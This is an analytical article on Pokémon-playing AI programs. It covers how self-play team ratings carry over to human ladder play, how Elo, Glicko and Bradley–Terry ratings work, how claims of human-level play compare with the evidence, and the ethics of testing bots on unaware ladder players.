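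The 16 teams that PokaiTrainer used in its first two ladder runs were of average strength. They ranked from 3rd to 459th, with a median of 217th. Yu had also rated them from 2,940 games they played against each other, and the two rankings agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.38. With only 16 teams, even this much agreement could be chance. Yu concludes that doing well against these 16 teams depends largely on matchups, as in the example with A, B and C.

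The highest-rated builds then played a round-robin of 32 teams. Each team played 93 games, and PokaiTrainer searched more deeply. Yu also entered a team that had won a recent tournament but had received a low rating.

| Build | Rank by earlier rating, among the 32 | Rank in the round-robin | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandstorm team with Staraptor | 11 | 1 | 76.3% |
| Rain team with Grimmsnarl | 22 | 8 | 62.4% |
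| Rain team with Metagross | 1 | 19 | 45.2% |
| Fast attacking team with Froslass and Scovillain | 8 | 21 | 40.9% |
| Tournament winner with Gengar | 32 | 32 | 24.7% |

Some of these changes follow a pattern, with sturdy teams rising and all-out attacking teams falling when the program searched more deeply. Yu attributes this to sturdy teams making battles last longer, which gives better decisions more turns to affect the result. The opponents had changed too, which could also explain the shifts. But when Yu compared games at two search budgets within the original collection, the three species that gained the most from deeper search were all among the sandstorm team's six. If Yu is right, the best team for a program depends on how well the program plays, so a builder who improves the program needs to check the choice of team again.

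The ratings largely agreed with human opinion, as teams popularized by established competitors dominated the top of the round-robin. The one surprise near the top was a sandstorm team built around Sceptile, which won 60.2% of its games and which Yu thinks few players would have chosen. An automatic team builder would be most useful if it could find unexpected teams like this that also worked against people.

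### The tournament winner that came last

The last-place team had won a recent major tournament. It combines Yawn, a move that puts its target to sleep unless the target leaves the field, with a Gengar that can stop opponents from leaving. Yu thinks the team did poorly because its plan depends on surprising people, and PokaiTrainer neither discovers such surprises nor falls for them.

That is plausible, because a program that plays both sides has no human opponent to surprise, and PokaiTrainer's search gives no value to hiding its reserves.

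Another possible explanation is that PokaiTrainer plays the team badly. Its ratings measure how well a team does when PokaiTrainer plays it, and a plan that takes several precise turns may need a player who understands it. A match between PokaiTrainer and the tournament winner, both using the same team, would help to separate the two explanations. If the winner did much better, the problem would be PokaiTrainer's play.

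### Stronger teams on the ladder

If self-play ratings carried over to games against people, PokaiTrainer should have won more often with better teams. Yu tested this in a third ladder run with the eight best teams from the round-robin, and dropped two of them after 91 sets. The opponents were about as strong as before, with an average rating of about 1310.

PokaiTrainer won 80 of 142 sets (56.3%), whereas it had won 59.3% of 150 with the 16 average teams. The difference could be due to chance, so the better teams may have helped a little, but there is no sign of a large gain. The round-robin winner went 15–8, while the two teams that Yu dropped went 5–8 and 5–7.

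Results also varied widely within the run. PokaiTrainer won 52 of its first 81 sets and only 28 of the next 61, including a stretch of 4 wins and 12 losses. Yu checked the teams, the search and the opponents' ratings during that stretch and found no cause other than luck. Anyone who had stopped after 81 sets would have concluded that the stronger teams worked.

### A card contest that also judges the deck

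In the Pokémon Trading Card Game, each player builds a 60-card deck and can't see the opponent's hand or the order of either deck. In 2026 the Pokémon Company opened a contest for programs that play the game. According to the company's article *Is AI ready to take on The Pokémon TCG?*, each player has ten minutes for the whole match and loses if that time runs out. Entrants choose cards from a fixed list, which Insider Gaming put at about 2,000.

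The first round had two parts. From 16 June to 17 August, teams could submit up to five programs a day, which played one another continuously on Kaggle for a ranking. This part had no prize money. In the second part, teams could submit a report by 14 September explaining the strategy behind their program. A single assessment covers the program's stability, the idea behind its deck and its results on Kaggle. The top eight teams receive $30,000 each and a place in the final, where the winner gets a further $50,000 and the runner-up $30,000. The organisers' schedule puts the final at the end of the year, though Insider Gaming reported that it would be in September.

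Entrants in the contest may build the deck themselves instead of having a program design it, according to The Pokémon Company's *FAQ*. A program's rank on Kaggle therefore reflects both its play and its deck, and a strong result could come mainly from an experienced human deck builder. The organisers could separate the two by having the finalists' programs replay their matches with the decks swapped.

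### Does variety in training produce general skill?

Optimists expect a program that trains on enough different teams to learn to play almost any team. Pessimists think that programs play well only with teams similar to those they trained on, and that the number of possible teams will always outgrow what training can cover.

Random battles provide some of the best evidence that skill carries over between teams, because a player almost never sees the same matchup twice. The program in *Jaxcalibur*, which combines search with training on millions of self-play games, reached a peak GXE of 95.3% in that format. Its developer thinks the method could extend to other one-against-one formats and, with more work, to battles with two creatures a side.

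However, the generator that makes the ladder's teams is also available for training, so Jaxcalibur can learn the moves and items that each species usually carries. Its success shows that a network with search can handle an enormous number of combinations of familiar parts, but not how the program would cope with a set of moves and items it had never seen. Jaxcalibur also can't build teams.

PokaiTrainer trained less and had a harder test. It played about 83,000 training games with its 663 teams, so it saw at most 38% of the possible pairings. On the ladder, where opponents could bring any legal team, it still beat more than half of them.

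In the private matches that Yu arranged, users could also give PokaiTrainer a team to play. They supplied 12 different teams, seven of which differed from every training team by at least one species. PokaiTrainer won 80 of 123 games (65%) with the users' teams and 18 of 31 (58%) with its own. It showed no sign of needing familiar teams, but one user supplied the teams for more than half of those 123 games, and the strength of the users is unknown.

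The best evidence that skill carries over poorly comes from policies that don't search. *VGC-Bench* networks lost to a specialist playing the specialist's own team. Metamon's policies sometimes made nonsensical moves against rare teams, although its developers had deliberately trained them on unusual ones. Yu used the *VGC-Bench* recipe to train a policy with 361 teams, but it lost to Greedy, a one-turn search that isn't trained on any team.

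*VGC-Bench* suggests, as Yu does, that a network can't store the results of every possible interaction, while a search can compute them as they arise. This would explain why PokaiTrainer copes with users' teams. But its search still relies on a value network that learned from the 663 training teams, so a new strategy could be unlike anything that network has seen, even if the simulator handles every move correctly.

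The evidence favours the view that skill at playing with and against teams carries over to new ones, as long as those consist mostly of familiar creatures and moves. There is much less support for optimism about choosing teams, since the best self-play ratings brought no clear gain against people.

A stricter test of general skill would keep some species and moves out of training, not only some teams. Such a test becomes possible whenever the official game changes which species are legal. Developers could stop training a program before the change, then measure how well it plays with the new teams in the first weeks, when human players are also still learning them.

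## What the claims of human-level play rest on

Developers use "human-level", "expert" and "superhuman" for very different achievements. Hu and colleagues claimed human parity for PokéLLMon after 105 ladder battles, while Brown and Sandholm claimed superhuman play for Libratus after 120,000 hands against four specialists.

The strongest evidence comes from matches against named champions, who are known to be good and are trying hard to win. These matches are expensive, so most involve only a few opponents. Anonymous ladder play supplies hundreds of opponents for free, but they have no reason to look for a program's weaknesses. Some builders have their program play a few dozen ladder games and project where its rating would settle. Games against other programs are the cheapest, but they are weak evidence of how a program compares with people unless some of those other programs have also played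 people. Claims based on anything other than champion matches usually depend on a rating.

### How the ratings work

Elo predicts a player's average score from the difference between two ratings:

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400)).

A player rated 1400 has an expected score, *E*, of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.2)), or about 61%, against one rated 1320. After the game, the rating changes by *K*(*S* − *E*), where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. According to Pokémon Showdown's *How the ladder works*, *K* is 50 for ratings from 1100 to 1299 and 40 from 1300 upwards. The 1400 player gains about 15 points for a win and loses about 25 for a defeat, so a 61% win rate keeps the rating steady on average.

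Recent games count most in this calculation. Suppose a player rated 1500 wins ten games and loses ten, all against opponents rated 1500. The player finishes at about 1432 if the wins come first and about 1568 if the losses come first.

Showdown starts every account at an Elo of 1000 and never lets it fall lower. In the Smogon forum thread *Rating uncertainty in PS ladder matches*, a player gives the example of two accounts at 1000. One is new and could belong to a world champion, while the other has lost so often that its GXE is 9.6%. Showdown will match them against each other because it pairs players by Elo.

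Glicko-1 keeps two numbers, a rating *r* and a deviation *D* that measures how uncertain the rating is. Showdown starts accounts at 1500 ± 130. The deviation shrinks as the player plays and grows while the player is away. After one game against an opponent with rating *r*ₒ and deviation *D*ₒ, the new rating is

*r* + *q* *g*(*D*ₒ)(*S* − *E*) / (1/*D*² + *q*² *g*(*D*ₒ)² *E*(1 − *E*)),

where

- *q* = ln(10)/400,
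- *g*(*D*) = 1/√(1 + 3*q*²*D*²/π²),
- *E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*g*(*D*ₒ)(*r* − *r*ₒ)/400)).

A newcomer who beats another newcomer gains about 40 points, and the winner's deviation falls from 130 to 123. An established player at 1500 ± 50 gains only about 7 points for the same win, because one result adds little information to a long record.

GXE is the score that Glicko-1 predicts against an opponent at 1500 ± 130:

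GXE = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*g*(√(*D*² + 130²))(*r* − 1500)/400)).

The losing account in the forum example has a Glicko-1 rating of 1066 ± 83, and the formula gives it a GXE of 9.6%, as the thread reports. GXE is therefore the chance of beating a typical player only if the typical player is rated close to 1500. Raising GXE from 50% to 55% takes about 40 Glicko points, while raising it from 90% to 95% takes about 140. The forum guide *Understanding Glicko Ratings* calls GXE harmful in any serious use and recommends using Glicko alone.

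A Bradley–Terry rating uses the same win formula as Elo if we write each strength as 10^(rating/400). The difference is that it fits all the results at once. The computer starts with any strengths and repeatedly replaces each one with

*s*ᵢ = (wins by *i*) / Σⱼ [*n*ᵢⱼ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)],

where *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of games between *i* and *j*, until the strengths stop changing. The order of the games doesn't matter, so the player with ten wins and ten losses ends at 1500 either way.

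### Where the rating systems disagree

Karten and colleagues applied four rating methods (Elo, Glicko-1, GXE and Bradley–Terry) to more than 1.6 million matches between Pokémon programs. All four produced the same top three programs, each of which had played at least 250 games. From fourth place down, the rankings differed systematically, and Elo sometimes differed from Bradley–Terry by more than the margins of error. Glicko-1 settled on the same ratings as Bradley–Terry while updating after every game, so the researchers prefer it to Elo for ranking programs, particularly when some have played far more games than others.

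Nobody knows the programs' true strengths, so the study can show which rating systems agree with each other but not which is most accurate. Bradley–Terry is still a reasonable standard here because its main assumption is that players don't change, and a frozen program doesn't. The disagreement between rating systems also mattered little in the 2025 contest's qualifying stage, where all the measures gave similar standings.

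### How ladder results mislead

A player's Elo rating on Showdown never settles completely, because *K* doesn't shrink as the player's record grows. If a player of constant skill always meets opponents with the same current rating, a *K* of 40 gives the player's rating a standard deviation of about 60 points. Over a long run, the player's highest rating will be well above their real level.

In PokaiTrainer's first ladder run, the account climbed from 1000 to a peak of 1492, which briefly put it in the format's top 500, but it fell out of the top 500 within ten sets. Yu reports the program's strength as 1350–1400. The peak is about two standard deviations above the middle of that range, which isn't surprising in a run of 75 sets.

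The third run went 52–29, reaching 1415, and then 28–33. The decline may have been luck, and Yu found no other cause. Yu reports no change at set 81, and dropped two of the teams only after set 91, so the dividing point is probably just where the results began to worsen. Luck alone produces a gap this large at some dividing point in well over a tenth of 142-set runs, compared with about 3% if the dividing point is chosen in advance.

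Win rates can mislead too. A ladder matches players with others of similar rating, so almost everyone who plays long enough, beginner or expert, wins about half their games. PokéLLMon's 48.6% win rate therefore shows that it was about as good as its opponents, but not how good they were. This is why Showdown's guide tells players not to judge skill by wins and losses.

Projections from a few games have wide margins of error. PokéChamp won 76% of the roughly 33 ladder games it finished in time, so its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 87%, which would make it between 60 and 330 Elo points stronger than its opponents. The projected Elo range of 1300–1500 is narrower than that, even before considering the games PokéChamp lost on time.

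Each format's ladder also has its own players. Foul Play peaked at 2341 in ninth-generation random battles and 1879 in ninth-generation OU, a gap that would give the higher-rated player a 93% chance of winning if both ratings came from the same ladder. The introduction to the PokéAgent Challenge warns that comparing ratings across formats is usually unfair. Comparing ratings over time is also risky. When Showdown changed its rating system, a staff announcement, *Don't panic*, told players that 1300 was now roughly equivalent to the old 2000. VGC Guide's *What is a “Good” Ladder Rating?* adds that the range of Elo ratings changes with the number of people playing.

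### The claims side by side

The table lists programs that faced named experts first and those that faced only anonymous players last. Poker margins are in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Program | Game, year | Opponents and games | Result | Claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus | Two-player poker, 2017 | 4 specialists, 120,000 hands | Won by 147 | Superhuman | Superhuman |
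| DeepStack | Two-player poker, 2017 | 33 professionals, 44,852 hands | Won by 492 | Expert-level | Better than professionals who don't specialise in this game |
| Pluribus | Six-player poker, 2019 | 13 professionals, 10,000 hands | Won by 48, standard error 25 | Superhuman | Probably better than top professionals, by an uncertain margin |
| Ataraxos | Stratego, 2025 | Top-ranked player, 20 games | 15 wins, 4 draws, 1 loss | Superhuman | Superhuman |
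| Obscuro | Fog of War chess, 2026 | Top-ranked player, 20 games | 16–4 | Superhuman | Better than the best player over a short match |
| Generals.io program | Generals.io, 2026 | Best player, 256 games; ladder, 1,069 games | 189–67; 82% | Superhuman | Superhuman, perhaps partly through speed |
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2, 2019 | World champions, 2 games; public, over 7,000 games | 2–0; 99.4% | Superhuman | At least champion level with 17 heroes |
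| DeepNash | Stratego, 2022 | Online players, 50 games | 42 wins | Expert-level | Strong, but below the top players |
| AlphaStar | StarCraft II, 2019 | Official ladder | Above 99.8% of ranked players | Grandmaster level | Grandmaster level on the ladder |
| Cicero | Diplomacy, 2022 | Online league, 40 games | Over twice the average score | Human-level | Well above the league's average player |
| Metamon's SyntheticRL-V2 | OU, generations 1–4, 2025 | Ladder, 603 battles | GXE 64–77% | Human-level | Clearly better than the average ladder player |
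| PokéChamp | OU, generation 9, 2025 | Ladder, 50 battles | 76% of finished games, about 51% of all | Expert-level | Level with its opponents under the normal clock |
| PokéLLMon | Random battles, generation 8, 2024 | Ladder, 105 battles | 48.6% | Human parity | Level with the opponents it met |
| PokaiTrainer | VGC, 2026 | Ladder, 150 sets | 59% | 1350–1400 Elo | Better than the typical opponent it met |

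The claims made for most of the Pokémon programs go beyond the evidence, and none of the programs has beaten a recognised champion in a long match.

### Testing on people who don't know

Most people who played a Pokémon program on the ladder didn't know it was a program. Yu's programs played nearly 2,000 ladder games between July and September 2026, including 681 in the three reported runs. Yu didn't ask for permission in advance, arguing that Showdown's rules didn't restrict bots and that earlier researchers had done the same. Yu also pointed to Showdown's 2025–2026 review of ladder bots, in which the main concern was usage statistics.

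Those statistics matter because Smogon sorts creatures into tiers by how often people use them. A creature with usage above about 4.5% belongs to OU, and players in the tier below can no longer use it. One bot can play so many games with the same team that it pushes a creature above that cutoff. In the thread *Ladder Bots and Usage-Based Tiering*, players blamed a bot for Excadrill's rising usage. The problem doesn't affect VGC, because the Pokémon Company decides which creatures are legal there.

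But players in the thread also complained about things that do apply to VGC. They said that people used bots to collect replays and scout opponents before tournaments, and that some bots climbed the ladder by stalling every turn until opponents quit. One player met the same bot in three of five games. Players also worried that bots could earn the ratings required to vote on bans, although VGC has no such votes. PokaiTrainer avoided the worst of this behaviour by playing one set at a time and forfeiting games it couldn't play instead of stalling, and it never lost on time in the reported runs. But its opponents couldn't choose whether to take part in an experiment.

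Others in the thread defended bot makers, saying that most were students or researchers. One described the owner of Foul Play's account as someone who only wanted to see how strong a bot could get. Some suggested registering bots so that their games could be left out of the statistics, or adopting a system like that of the chess site Lichess, where anyone can challenge a community member's bot. A ban would have been hard to enforce because, as an administrator explained, confirming that an account belongs to a bot requires the site's most restricted access, which only four people have.

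The leader of the OU tier proposed letting officials veto a tier change if they had evidence that bots had caused it. Staff instead locked the thread while they built a technical solution. They had also checked the latest tier changes with the tier leaders and found no manipulation. Yu reports that the review closed in April 2026 with technical limits on ladder bots and no new rule. When Yu contacted Showdown in August, staff said they would probably revise the policy soon, and in October Smogon made registration compulsory.

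Registration could make blind tests harder, but these tests are valuable because people who know that they are playing a bot may play differently, as PokéChamp's developers found at live demonstrations. According to the rating thread, Chess.com approves some strong players' fresh accounts in advance and refunds the rating points that their opponents lose. As a compromise, Showdown could do the same for research bots. It could also ask players whether they are willing to meet one occasionally, and tell them after the game when they have.

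The PokéAgent organisers avoided the problem by running a separate server for programs. People can play there too, knowing that their opponents are bots. Some of the organisers' programs also have ratings from the human ladder, which helps to relate results on the two servers. The relation is only rough, because Metamon's later models improved much more against programs than against people.

### What a convincing test would look like

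In the poker and Stratego matches, the programs faced named opponents of known strength, who played for money, often knew that the program wouldn't adapt, and had time to study it. A Pokémon test could do the same, but it would need many more games than Niemeijer played against Ataraxos. Strong Pokémon players often lose to weaker ones through bad luck, so even the best program might win only 55% of games against champions. With 20 games, a program would have to win 15 to rule out luck at the usual 5% level. With 800 games, 428 wins would be enough, and a program with a true win rate of 55% would have about an 80% chance of winning that many.

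Eight recent VGC champions could each play 100 games against the program, in best-of-three sets over several weeks. The games should follow the official rules, including open team sheets and the official clock. PokaiTrainer's longer search took a median of 23 seconds per decision, so it would use up each player's seven-minute allowance after about 18 decisions. The builders should freeze the program and publish the number of games in advance, so that they can't stop after a good streak.

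Each side should choose its own team, as in a tournament. The players could then replay some matchups with the teams swapped, to show how much of the result came from the teams and how much from the play.

The eight champions should also play one another under the same conditions. A Bradley–Terry fit to all the games would then place the program on the same scale as the people. The program could fairly be called "expert-level" if it finished in the middle of the group, and "superhuman" for that format and its current rules if it finished clearly above all eight.

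A correction for luck could reduce the number of games needed. After each chance event, researchers would compare the estimated value of the resulting position with the average over all possible outcomes, then subtract the difference from the game's result. These corrections average to zero, so poor estimates wouldn't bias the result, but good ones would remove more of the luck. AIVAT, which the GTO Wizard benchmark used, applies the same idea to poker. Pokémon researchers would need the exact probability of every outcome, which PokaiEngine can calculate when it doesn't discard rare branches.

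If each player were paid what Niemeijer was, $1,000 plus $100 per win, the test would cost about $48,000 against a program that won half its games. The four professionals who played Libratus shared $200,000.
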